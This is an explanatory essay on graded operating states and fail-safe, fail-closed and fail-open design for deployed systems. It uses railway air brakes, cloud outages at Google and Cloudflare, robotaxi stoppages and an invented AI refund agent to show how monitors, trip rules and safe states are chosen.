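# Graded operating states and fail-closed design for deployed AI systems

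## What it means to restrict or halt a running system

When a deployed AI system becomes unreliable, its operators can shut it down, or they can keep it running and restrict what it may do, for instance by capping how much it can spend or requiring a person to approve its decisions. Engineers have long designed trains, aircraft and power stations this way, with several named states between full operation and shutdown and rules for moving between them.

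An *operating state* is a named condition that determines what a system may do. Normal operation is one such state, and the halted state, in which the system does no work, is another. In the *restricted states* between these two, the system still works but may do less than normal.

### Faults, failures and hazards

Engineers give "fault", "failure" and "hazard" distinct meanings because a rule designed to detect one of them can miss the others. In everyday speech, the words are almost interchangeable.

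A *fault* is a defect, such as a cracked hose, a mistake in a line of code or an out-of-date price list. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), list faults, errors and failures as the threats to a dependable system. A fault puts part of the system into an incorrect condition, called an error, which may then reach the people who rely on the system, as a failure. A *failure* occurs when a system or component does not perform its intended function for the time and under the conditions specified. This definition is close to one that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gave in 1995, which Ladkin quotes. A *hazard* is a condition of the whole system. Thomas (2013) defines it as a state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss if it is combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment.

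A fault, a failure or a hazard can occur alone. A mistake in code that nobody ever runs is a fault without a failure. A train that will not start from the platform has failed, but it may endanger no one. A hazard with no failure behind it is the awkward case for a safety designer. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, addresses this case. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), it covers risks that arise when a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities, or is misused in a way its makers could have foreseen. Leveson (2013), in *What is STPA?*, reaches the same point from the study of accidents. Her method of hazard analysis finds more causes than traditional methods do, and many of them involve no failure.

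Leveson (1995) defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses, which is an ideal. The National Academies committee treats safety as a matter of degree. It defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when the risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. Under the committee's definition, a restricted state can bring the risk below that level by making harm less frequent or less severe while the system keeps working.

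### A signal, a rule and a state to move to

Any scheme for restricting or halting a running system needs a reliability signal, a decision rule, and a state to move to. A *reliability signal* is a measurement taken during operation that bears on whether the system's outputs are trustworthy. The *monitor* is the component that applies the rule, which turns readings of the signal into a decision. A *trip* is an automatic move to a more restricted state or to a halt.

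The railway air brake has had all three since the 1870s. In 1869 the American inventor George Westinghouse equipped a Pennsylvania Railroad locomotive with a brake that worked by compressed air. A steam-driven pump on the locomotive compressed the air, and when the driver opened a valve, the air ran through hoses to the cars and applied their brakes. According to a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the train lost braking power if a hose leaked or came apart. Westinghouse wrote in *Improvement in steam-power air-brakes and signals* (1872) that a broken pipe was useless for braking from the break to the rear of the train, so if a train broke in two, the half without the locomotive lost its brakes.

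Westinghouse received two patents for his remedy on 5 March 1872. (His earlier, direct brake dates from 1869, a year often given for the automatic brake; ASME's *Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake* gives both years.) In *Improvement in steam air-brakes* (1872), every car carries its own small reservoir of compressed air, and a rupture of the main reservoir or any brake pipe applies the brakes using that air. The companion patent added mechanical triggers. A rod beneath the car strikes the ground or the ties if the car leaves the track, and a cord pulls a valve over if a coupling breaks.

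Railways almost everywhere later adopted the version that uses a *triple valve*. *Improvement in steam and air brakes* (Westinghouse, 1873) describes step by step how the valve works. Each car has a box containing three valves on one stem.

1. The driver fills the train's air pipe. The pressure pushes the stem one way, air flows through into the car's reservoir and fills it, and the brake cylinder stands open to the outside air. The brakes are off.
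2. The pipe loses its air. Perhaps the driver let it out on purpose, perhaps a hose burst or a carriage came loose; the valve responds in the same way to all of them.
3. The air in the reservoir now pushes the stem the other way. This movement shuts off the pipe, closes the opening to the outside and opens a path from the reservoir to the brake cylinder.
4. The stored air presses the brakes on, and the train stops.

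The signal here is the pressure in the pipe. The rule is built into the stem, which moves when that pressure falls far enough below the pressure in the reservoir. The target state is a train with its brakes on. If a hose breaks, the loss of pressure applies the brakes without anyone having to notice the break or send a command, and each car already carries the energy needed to stop. A design is *fail-closed* if a failure or missing information blocks the action. The next section distinguishes this term from related ones.

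Even this brake can fail. A driver who brakes repeatedly without letting the reservoirs refill can drain them until little braking force remains. A subtler failure involves the cocks at the ends of each car's pipe, which let yard workers uncouple cars without setting the brakes. If a worker couples a train and forgets to reopen a cock, the driver can release all the air in front of it, but the air trapped behind it will hold off the brakes on the remaining cars. Every valve on those cars works and the pressure there is normal, but that pressure no longer shows whether the driver is trying to brake.

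### Why a learned model strains the scheme

With the air brake a reading that looks healthy and means nothing is a rare accident. With AI systems it is an everyday possibility.

Operators of ordinary software check that the server responds, that it responds in time, that it has memory to spare and that its output has the right format. A crashed program fails these checks at once. A *learned model*, which is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples rather than from rules someone wrote, also fails them when it crashes. But it can pass every check and still return a wrong answer, because a wrong answer takes no longer to produce than a right one and has the same format. A rule that depends on these checks to detect trouble would not be triggered in that case.

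The National Academies committee describes several ways this happens. One image classifier, built to tell bears from dogs, relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear, so it would have appeared to work as long as the bears were in snow. Another cause is *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. Training tends to keep the overall error rate low by allowing more errors on rare cases. If developers train a medical imaging system on patients at a university hospital, and a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients then adopts it, cases that were rare become common and the error rate rises, even though the software is unchanged.

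It can even be hard to tell whether a component has failed. Engineers write down what a conventional component should do, and it fails when it does something else. According to the committee, a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. When an input is unlike any of the examples, a monitor may have nothing to compare the output with.

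A second detector could check whether the model is in a familiar situation. The committee considers two kinds. The first checks whether the system is inside its *operational domain*, the range of conditions its designers built it for. If a car's automated driving is meant only for freeways in daylight and good weather, the detector might use GPS to locate the car and a camera to judge light and fog. However, the camera part relies on learned vision, which makes its own errors. The second kind looks for types of objects that were absent from training. But neural networks learn only the features their training task required. If a new type of object differs from known ones in some respect that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it as something familiar, and the detector will miss it. Developers can measure a detector on unusual cases they kept back for testing, but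 the committee found that the result depends on future unusual cases resembling the ones collected, which nobody can check before deployment.

Such detectors can still catch a great deal, but they cannot offer the near-certainty of the triple valve, and safety engineers apply a severe standard. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* that machine learning researchers may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent, while for safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹". Taken at face value, that compares three wrong answers in a hundred with one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since the lecture notes *Dependability foundations* give 10⁻⁹ as an avionics design target for the rate of failures over time rather than the share of wrong answers, but the gap is enormous on any conversion.

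Conventional software can also make silent errors, as when a payroll program with the wrong tax formula runs smoothly but pays the wrong amounts. An engineer who finds the wrong formula can correct it, whereas a learned model will always have some error rate. A Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter, *Planning for Mistakes*, therefore advises designers to treat a model as an unreliable component that may err "for unknown reasons at unknown times", and to design the rest of the system accordingly. The National Academies committee wants systems to hedge when they are uncertain. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer rather than stop or carry on as normal. This is cautious and may also give the cameras a good enough view to identify the object.

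The committee draws its examples mostly from cameras, vehicles, robots and medical images. Applying its findings to AI agents that read and write text is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because those agents also have trouble with incomplete training data and unfamiliar inputs.

### An invented example: the refund agent

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. An online shop uses an AI agent, a language model with access to the shop's order records and payment system, to handle refund requests. When a customer writes in, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy and decides whether to give a refund. It then replies to the customer and, if it has approved the refund, sends the money. The shop has defined four operating states for the agent.

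| State | What the agent may do | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Decide and pay any refund that the policy permits | Look over a sample of cases afterwards |
| Restricted | Decide and pay refunds up to a limit, say $100; prepare larger ones | Approve or reject each refund above the limit |
| Read-only | Look up orders and draft a decision and a reply | Check each draft, send the reply and make the payment |
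| Halted | Nothing | Handle every request themselves, or let requests wait |

Both middle rows are restricted states in the general sense, but in this example "restricted" on its own means the state with the payment limit.

Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, and an employee forgets to replace the policy document that the agent consults. The old document is the fault. The first failure occurs when the agent refunds a pair of shoes on day 45. The hazard is the resulting condition, in which an agent with the wrong rules can pay out money unchecked. How much the shop loses depends on how many customers with late returns write in. The server still responds promptly, payments go through and customers are pleased, so no technical check detects the problem. Only monitoring the agent's decisions, such as the share of requests it approves, might reveal it.

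A hazard can also arise here without any fault. Customers may learn from one another that a certain story about a damaged parcel nearly always gets a refund. The shop then loses money even though the policy document is current and the agent applies it as written.

The payment limit would not have stopped the refund for the shoes if they cost $80. In the read-only state, the agent would still have drafted the wrong decision, and the shop would have relied on an employee to catch it. A halt would have prevented the payment, but it would also have delayed every refund customers were owed until staff could process it.

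### What the designer has to decide

Before the agent goes live, its designer has to decide whether it should keep making payments or stop when a signal goes missing or the monitor breaks. She has to work out whether a halt is harmless, and for how long, given that customers are waiting for their money. She also has to decide how many states there should be, what each one permits, and whether a less capable model should answer customers while the main one is unavailable.

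The designer must also choose which signals to monitor and how bad a reading must be to cause a trip. A very sensitive rule will restrict an agent that is working acceptably (a *false trip*), and a lax one will leave an unreliable agent running (a *missed trip*). She also has to decide whether a simpler program that her team can test thoroughly should take over the payments after a trip. If people take over instead, she must decide how the cases will reach them and how much time they will have for each. Finally, she must specify who may halt the agent, who may return it to normal, and what that person must check first.

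## Fail-safe, fail-closed, fail-open and fail-operational

Engineers have several terms for how a system such as the refund agent behaves when its monitor or another part breaks. People often treat "fail-safe" and "fail-closed" as synonyms, although they can require opposite designs.

### The terms

A system is *fail-safe* if it is designed so that a failure leads to the least harmful condition, whichever that is. The term doesn't specify how the design achieves this. When something fails or information is missing, a *fail-closed* design blocks the action, as the air brake does, and a *fail-open* design lets it go ahead. Both terms are unclear unless the action is specified. Electrical vocabulary adds to the confusion, because an open circuit stops the current and a closed one carries it, so a relay that "fails open" may cut the power. Security engineers sometimes write *fail-secure* for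 fail-closed.

A *fail-operational* system keeps its essential function after a failure, which requires redundant components. For example, three computers might each calculate the same steering command, with the system obeying any two that agree. A system is fail-operational only up to a certain number of failures. If one computer drops out and the other two then disagree, the system can detect the error but cannot determine which computer made it, and may have to switch itself off.

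A *fail-silent* component delivers either a correct output or none at all. The rest of the system determines what happens when it delivers nothing. Suppose the shop has a separate program that checks refunds for fraud, and it goes silent. If the payment system waits for the checker's approval, the refund stops and the design is fail-closed. If the payment system pays unless the checker objects, the refund goes through and the design is fail-open. A learned model is not fail-silent, because it also delivers wrong answers.

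### Four devices that separate the terms

The table shows what each direction does to four familiar devices.

| Device | The action | If failure blocks it | If failure lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric lock on an office exit | Letting people through the door | People cannot escape a fire | Anyone can walk in during a power cut |
| Valve in a cooling line | Letting coolant flow | The machine overheats | Coolant keeps flowing, needed or not |
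| Firewall, a filter between two networks | Passing traffic | Staff lose their connection | Hostile traffic gets in unfiltered |
| An aircraft's flight controls | Moving the control surfaces | The crew cannot steer | The surfaces obey unchecked commands |

An electric lock on an office door should release when the power fails, because people may be inside, but the same lock on a cabinet of prescription drugs should stay locked. A single door may need to open from the inside and stay locked from the outside. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. Such a door can have a push bar on the inside that works the latch by hand and no handle on the street side, so it needs no electricity.

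When a valve loses power, a spring often moves it to a position the designer chose. On a fuel line, the spring should close the valve. On a cooling line, closing the valve can destroy the machine it cools, so a part can be fail-closed and still be unsafe. Opening the valve is usually safer on a cooling line, but if a pipe has burst downstream, an open valve drains the coolant.

The firewall is the best case for fail-closed design, at least where the network behind it holds secrets and can go without a connection for an hour. Neither failing open nor failing closed is acceptable for the flight controls, because an aircraft needs steering until it lands. Its designers therefore aim for fail-operational controls.

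### How security engineers came to equate "safe" with "closed"

Software engineers often take "fail-safe" to mean "fail-closed", a habit that traces back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. In that paper, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed eight principles for designing secure systems, including "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. This principle bases access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so a user has no access unless some rule grants it.

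Saltzer and Schroeder's reason concerns what happens when the rules contain a mistake. Suppose an office keeps a list of people who may open a file, and a clerk forgets to add Alice. Alice is locked out and complains the same day. If the office instead lists the people who may not open the file, and the clerk forgets to add Bob, Bob reads the file and nobody has any reason to complain. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to refuse access, which they call a safe situation because someone will notice it quickly, while a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to allow access and may go unnoticed. One reason to fail closed is therefore that it makes failures visible.

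Saltzer and Schroeder's argument was about protecting stored information from unauthorized use or modification. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, the security researcher Fabio Massacci points out that a user whose request fails can still use whatever information she could use before, so the refusal leaves the system no less secure than it was. This reasoning assumes that the system's purpose is to provide information. When the purpose is to control a physical object, refusing a request may leave no one in control of the object.

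Modern security standards contain both the older rule and a more general one. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control that denies network traffic by default and allows it by exception. A related control, "fail secure", covers firewalls, routers and similar devices at the edge of a network. If such a device fails, the failure must not let outside information in or release information without authorization.

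Two other controls in the catalogue do not specify a direction of failure. "Fail in known state" requires an organization to identify the failures it covers, the components they may affect, the state the system should enter and the information it should preserve to make restarting easier. "Safe mode" requires the system to enter a restricted mode of operation when it detects certain conditions, and either a person or the system itself may trigger the change. NIST lists military operations, civilian spaceflight, nuclear power plants and air traffic control as settings for it. A safe mode in this sense is a restricted state, since the system continues to perform selected functions.

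Both controls leave the organization to fill in the conditions, the restrictions and the known state, and neither specifies which state would be safe. Massacci makes the same complaint about a US Department of Homeland Security catalogue, which requires organizations to select an appropriate failure mode, open or closed, without explaining how.

### The argument for failing closed

The usual case for a fail-closed design rests on three premises.

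1. If nobody knows whether a system is working properly, its operators must treat it as unsafe.
2. Blocking an action costs less than taking a wrong one.
3. The system can block the action in time.

If all three are true, a system that has lost its reliability signal should block. Each of them is open to challenge.

Treating an unknown state as unsafe can cause false trips, because a monitor can go down for reasons unrelated to the system it watches. If a refund agent's monitor goes offline every Tuesday night for a software update, the agent is as reliable during the update as it was an hour before. Treating it as unsafe produces a false trip every week, and staff who see enough of those will learn to override them.

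A missing signal from the monitor usually makes an error more likely, for two reasons. The agent and its monitor often share a database, a network or a power supply, so whatever stopped the monitor may have damaged the agent too. People who would gain from a wrong action may also disable the monitor on purpose. For example, a fraudster has a reason to overload a fraud checker if refunds go through whenever it is down. Both reasons are weaker when the monitor shares nothing with the system and nobody stands to profit from its absence, so the designer has to estimate how much more likely an error is.

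The case for failing closed depends on blocking doing less harm than continuing, which may not be true of physical systems. Massacci describes an attack in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta that flooded the internet connection of the heating controllers in apartment blocks. The controllers lost contact with their remote server and kept restarting to reconnect, which eventually shut the heating down. Residents went cold until someone disconnected the controllers by hand and put them behind a firewall.

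His other example is the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, in which anti-stall software acting on faulty sensor readings pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Massacci describes this as the software refusing the pilots' request for control. The comparison is loose, because the software kept acting on a bad measurement rather than checking anyone's permission, but it illustrates his point that being unable to override a machine does not make a person safe.

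A defender of fail-closed design can answer that the heating controllers blocked the wrong thing, since they could have given up the internet connection and kept the radiators warm. A backup check might also replace the missing one. Under NIST's "alternative security mechanisms" control, an organization switches to a backup when the main check is unavailable, even if the backup is less effective. These are good answers, but they replace the premise with a comparison of the consequences of blocking and allowing each action, and sometimes that comparison will favour allowing it.

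**The system can block in time.** A refund is easy to block because the money stays where it is until the agent sends it. A moving machine is harder to block safely. Cutting off commands to a moving car does not stop it, and robotaxis that did stop have blocked traffic, which the next section covers. Software can also be interrupted partway through a task. If the refund agent cancels a customer's order and then loses permission to issue the refund, the customer is left without the shoes or the money.

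Failing closed assumes that stopping is safe. Designers can often make that true in advance, as Westinghouse did by putting an air reservoir on every train car. In software, they can place the check immediately before any step that can't be undone, and group related steps so that the system completes all of them or none. Where no preparation can make stopping safe, as with an aircraft at 10,000 metres, the argument for failing closed does not apply.

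### When to block a single decision

We can turn the premise about losses into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, *W* the loss from taking a wrong action, and *B* the loss from blocking an action, which the operator bears whether the action was right or wrong. Taking a correct action causes no loss.

- If the system lets the action proceed, the expected cost is *p* × *W*.
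- If the system blocks the action, the cost is *B*.

Blocking is cheaper when *p* × *W* is greater than *B*, which is the same as saying

*p* > *B*/*W*.

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $200, and checking a blocked refund takes $4 worth of an employee's time. Then *B*/*W* is 4/200, or 2 percent. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, letting the refund through costs $2 on average, which is less than the $4 for a check. At 5 percent the average loss is $10, so the check is worth paying for even though the agent is right 95 times in 100.

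The threshold falls as the refund gets larger. If a check costs $4 and a wrong refund costs the shop the amount it pays out, the threshold is 20 percent for a $20 refund and 0.4 percent for a $1,000 refund. This is a reason to limit payments in the agent's restricted state. If the agent has a 4 percent chance of error on each refund, the limit under this rule is $100. If the chance rises to 8 percent, the limit should drop to $50.

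The calculation so far assumes that the employee catches every mistake. If she catches only a share *c* of the wrong refunds that reach her, blocking still costs *B* but prevents only *c* × *p* × *W* of the loss, so the threshold becomes *B*/(*c* × *W*). If she catches 80 percent, the shop's threshold rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. If she approves everything, blocking prevents no loss and isn't worth its cost at any error rate.

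The rule also shows how likely trouble must be before a missing signal justifies a block. Suppose the agent errs on 1 percent of refunds in normal conditions and on 30 percent when something is badly wrong, such as a corrupted order database. If *q* is the probability that the monitor's silence accompanies real trouble, the agent's chance of error when the monitor goes silent is 0.01 × (1 − *q*) + 0.30 × *q*. This exceeds 2 percent once *q* is greater than 1/29, or about 3.4 percent, so for a $200 refund the shop should fail closed even on a weak suspicion of trouble. It can let the agent continue during the scheduled Tuesday update, when it knows why the monitor is silent.

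No level of suspicion justifies blocking an action when blocking does at least as much harm as the error it would prevent. For example, a program might route emergency calls to ambulance stations at night, when only one human dispatcher is on duty. If it sends a call to the wrong station, 4 minutes are lost before the staff there pass it on. If it holds the call for the dispatcher, the caller waits 10 minutes. *B*/*W* is then 10/4, or 2.5, which is higher than any probability can be. Even if the program chose the wrong station every time, callers would get help sooner than if they waited for the dispatcher.

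This way of reasoning about machine decisions is older than current AI. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition machines that can either name a pattern or reject it. The machine works out the probability of each possible answer and gives the most likely one, but rejects the pattern if that answer's probability is below a set level. When the most likely answer has probability *h*, the chance of error is 1 − *h*, so if the penalty is *B* for a rejection and *W* for an error, the machine should reject when 1 − *h* is greater than *B*/*W*. Chow showed that no other rule gives fewer errors for the same share of rejections.

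Chow's rule requires the true probabilities, and an AI model's stated confidence may be far from them. An operator who has measured an average error rate of 1 percent also cannot assume that every refund carries a 1 percent risk, because unusual requests may be much riskier. The rule applies to one decision at a time, and "Setting the threshold for a trip" covers how often a monitor errs over weeks of operation. The rule also assumes that blocking an action does the same harm however many others the system blocks with it. Two outages in 2025 show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

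### Google Cloud, June 2025

A program called Service Control checks that every request a customer's software sends to Google Cloud is authorized and that the customer is within its usage quota. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains how this program brought down services around the world.

On 29 May 2025 Google added new quota checks to Service Control. Engineers released the code region by region, which should have exposed any fault while it was confined to one place. But the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed yet. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone entered a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so in every region Service Control crashed, restarted, read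 the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. They had built a switch to turn off the new feature, and it took effect everywhere within 40 minutes of the start. Recovery in the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on.

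*When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025), an engineer's commentary on the outage, says that Service Control failed closed. This is right in the sense that requests stopped when the check stopped. But Google's report doesn't mention any decision to block requests in such a case. The program crashed, and everything that needed its approval failed. Systems can fail closed in this way without anyone having weighed *B* against *W*.

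Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts and make it fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one of its checks fails. This makes sense for quota checks. If a quota check is down for an hour, some customers will exceed their allotment, but Google can bill or restrict them later, whereas blocking requests would stop every customer, including those far below their limits. For authorization checks, failing open would be dangerous because it could expose one customer's data to another. Google's report, as reprinted by Ventrata, does not specify which of the two kinds of check will fail open.

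### Cloudflare, November 2025

The second outage began in a machine-learning system at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare sells a service in which a model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, or automated program, and website owners can block requests by score. The model depends on a file listing its *features*, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare sends out a new version of this file every few minutes to keep up with new kinds of bots.

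Cloudflare (2025) traced its 18 November outage to a change that engineers made to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the feature file then began returning duplicate rows, and the file more than doubled in length. The software that read the file had a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use. When the new file exceeded that limit, the software crashed instead of rejecting the file. Visitors to many websites saw error pages from about 11:20. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

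Different parts of Cloudflare's network responded to the same bad day in different ways:

- **The newer traffic software** returned errors for any request that depended on the bot detector. It failed closed.
- **The older traffic software** returned no errors, but it gave every request a score of zero. Website owners who had chosen to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of human visitors. Owners who did not use the scores noticed nothing.
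- **The email filter** lost a source of information about the reputation of senders. It went on delivering mail and caught spam less accurately. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers.
- **The login service**, which controls who may enter customers' internal applications, refused most new logins. Nobody whose login failed reached the application behind it, and people who had already logged in could carry on.

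The login service blocked many legitimate users, but failing closed was right for a system that guards private applications. The email filter failed open, and Cloudflare judged the impact to be small. The older traffic software's failure is the most troubling of the four because zero looked like an ordinary score, so the websites' blocking rules ran as written and produced wrong results. Silent errors of this kind make learned models hard to monitor.

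For most websites, a crashed bot detector is a poor reason to refuse visitors. One more bot reading a public page does little harm, while turning away a customer may lose a sale, so *B* is often greater than *W*. The comparison can go the other way on a login page under attack from a program trying stolen passwords. Cloudflare ended the outage by restoring an earlier version of the file. It would have been better than failing open or failing closed if the software had rejected the oversized file and kept the previous one, which NIST calls failing to a known state. The software would then have gone on scoring requests with slightly old features.

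These cases only partly support Saltzer and Schroeder's point about visibility. Both companies learned within minutes that something was wrong, as one would expect when a system refuses its users, but a visible failure doesn't necessarily reveal its cause. At Cloudflare, the errors came and went because for a time only some of the database's machines were producing bad files. Engineers suspected an attack and took over two hours to focus on the feature file.

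Every fail-closed check also adds its own downtime to that of the system behind it. A check that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost 9 hours a year. If a request must pass five such checks, and they fail at different times, the service is unavailable for about 44 hours a year even if the system behind them never fails.

### When nobody can review an AI agent's action

Despite outages like Google's, OpenAI advises developers to make checks fail closed when their AI agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. Such an agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a program or change a file. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells developers to compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope of the work before it runs, to deny unauthorized actions, and to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them. If review is unavailable, the workflow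 should "fail closed".

The two companies' choices are consistent because they face different costs. Suppose a firm hires an agent to test its own servers for weaknesses, and an attack on the wrong target would cost $500,000 in damage and legal claims. If pausing the test costs $500 in lost time, *B*/*W* is 0.1 percent, and the agent should wait unless it is more than 99.9 percent certain that the target is within scope. The block affects one agent on one job, whereas Service Control handled requests for all of Google Cloud's customers. The condition about time is also met, since the review happens before the tool call runs. OpenAI limits the advice to workflows that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. For an agent that only summarizes articles, the same calculation could easily favour carrying on.

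The refund agent falls between these cases, and the shop can choose whether each action fails open or closed. If the fraud checker goes down overnight, the agent can keep acknowledging customers' messages, because a needless acknowledgement does almost no harm. It can probably also issue a $20 refund. A $1,000 refund should wait until an employee can review it in the morning, since few customers lose much by waiting seven hours for money that normally takes days to arrive.

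Whether the payment waits depends on how the code handles a missing reply. A program that asks a reviewer for a decision usually gives up after a fixed time, say ten seconds. If the programmer has written "pay unless the reviewer objects", the payment then goes through and the design fails open, whatever the company's policy is. If she has written "pay only if an approval has arrived", the design fails closed, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of permission applied to a payment. She can find out which version she has by switching the reviewer off in a test and watching whether the money moves. Without such a test, the timeout code might not run until a real failure, just as Google's faulty code passed through every region without running once.

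## When stopping is not safe

The shop's refund agent can usually stay stopped until morning without much harm, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash within minutes. Before making a system halt whenever something goes wrong, a designer has to know what the halt would do. The effect depends on where the system is and how many other systems stop at the same time.

### Three tests of a safe state

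A *safe state* is a condition that a system can reach in time and remain in without unacceptable risk.

1. The system can reach it from its present condition, using only the parts that still work.
2. The system can reach it before harm occurs, which means that detection time + decision time + transition time < time to harm.
3. The system can hold it until help arrives or normal work can resume.

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its forward sensors fail. Its stored map and last readings can keep it in its lane for another 10 seconds, which is the time to harm. The car needs 1 second to detect the failure and choose a response, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 5, so it can be stationary in its lane after 6 seconds. That passes the second test but fails the third, because the traffic behind is still moving at 108 km/h. The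 car could stand on the hard shoulder for an hour, but getting there takes 15 seconds, which brings the total to 16 seconds and exceeds the time to harm.

This car has no safe state. A fail-safe design would still choose the less harmful of the two stops, probably the one in the lane with the hazard lights flashing, but even that stop may be far from safe. Adding a separate radar that can guide the car for 20 seconds after the main sensors fail would let it reach the shoulder.

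The third test also depends on how long the wait lasts. For example, people stuck in a lift between floors can usually tolerate an hour's wait, but being trapped there for a weekend would be dangerous.

### The minimal risk condition

The usual name for a road vehicle's safe state is a *minimal risk condition*, a term from J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering association SAE International. It means a stable, stopped condition to which a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the journey cannot or should not continue. J3016 also grades driving systems from level 0 to level 5. A level 3 system may rely on a person in the car to take over when alerted, but a level 4 system, the kind that robotaxis use, has to reach a minimal risk condition without that help.

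Despite the word "minimal", the standard sets no upper limit on the risk that remains. A stop in the current lane can qualify, and so can a stop at the roadside. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says that he has pushed for four years to add a floor to the concept, a minimum that any such stop would have to meet. (He adds that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which at least promises less.)

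Smith's test compares the car with a human driver. He would class a robotaxi as level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for remote assistance, or if it reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably level 3. The distinction matters because a level 3 system depends on a person being available, and a robotaxi may have nobody in the driving seat.

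### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

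In some cases, however, a car first sent a request to Waymo's staff to confirm that its choice was safe. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Replies came late, and cars stood in streets that were already jammed.

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark lights, and acknowledges that its delays contributed. Both claims are plausible, since police had to direct traffic at major junctions. But Waymo's account does not give the number of cars that waited or the length of the delays. Without those figures, we can tell from the 7,000 crossings that the procedure often worked, but not how often it failed.

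A single car can safely wait at a stop line for confirmation if the answer comes in 10 seconds. But if 300 cars are waiting and staff can answer 40 requests a minute, the last car waits seven and a half minutes and becomes an obstruction, even though the car and the junction are the same. A designer could limit the obstruction by having the car move to the kerb before it asks, or by setting a time after which it stops waiting and pulls over.

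Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested three possibilities. The power cut might have taken down the wireless links, the cars might have rejected the remote staff's advice, or the company might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's account fits the third best. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free one particular car before they could free those behind it. A system that handles each car as a separate request cannot work out that order.

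Waymo's main remedy is to notify its cars of regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. In the previous section's rule, *B* is the harm from blocking an action. Each waiting car raises *B* by adding to the congestion, so a check worth making for one car may not be worth making for hundreds. But if the cars request confirmation less often, staff will catch fewer wrong decisions. Waymo has not said how often the confirmation changed what a car did.

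Later in the outage, Waymo paused the service in the area. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves. This also stopped the cars, but only after they had moved out of traffic.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stopped across the Chinese city of Wuhan, though there was no power cut. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped.

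Some of the cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads. The doors opened, but according to AP (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. The longest wait was nearly two hours. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports several rear-end collisions, though police recorded no injuries. Stopping in a fast lane reduces the energy of a collision that the car itself might cause, but it does not prevent vehicles behind from hitting the car.

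Help was unreliable too. TechNode reports that the SOS buttons in the cars failed and the phone lines were busy. One passenger did get through on the SOS button and, according to AP, saw a message on his screen that staff would arrive within 5 minutes. Nobody had come by the time he let himself out. For a passenger on an elevated road, the third test depended on how soon somebody would arrive, and the company had far more cars to reach than usual.

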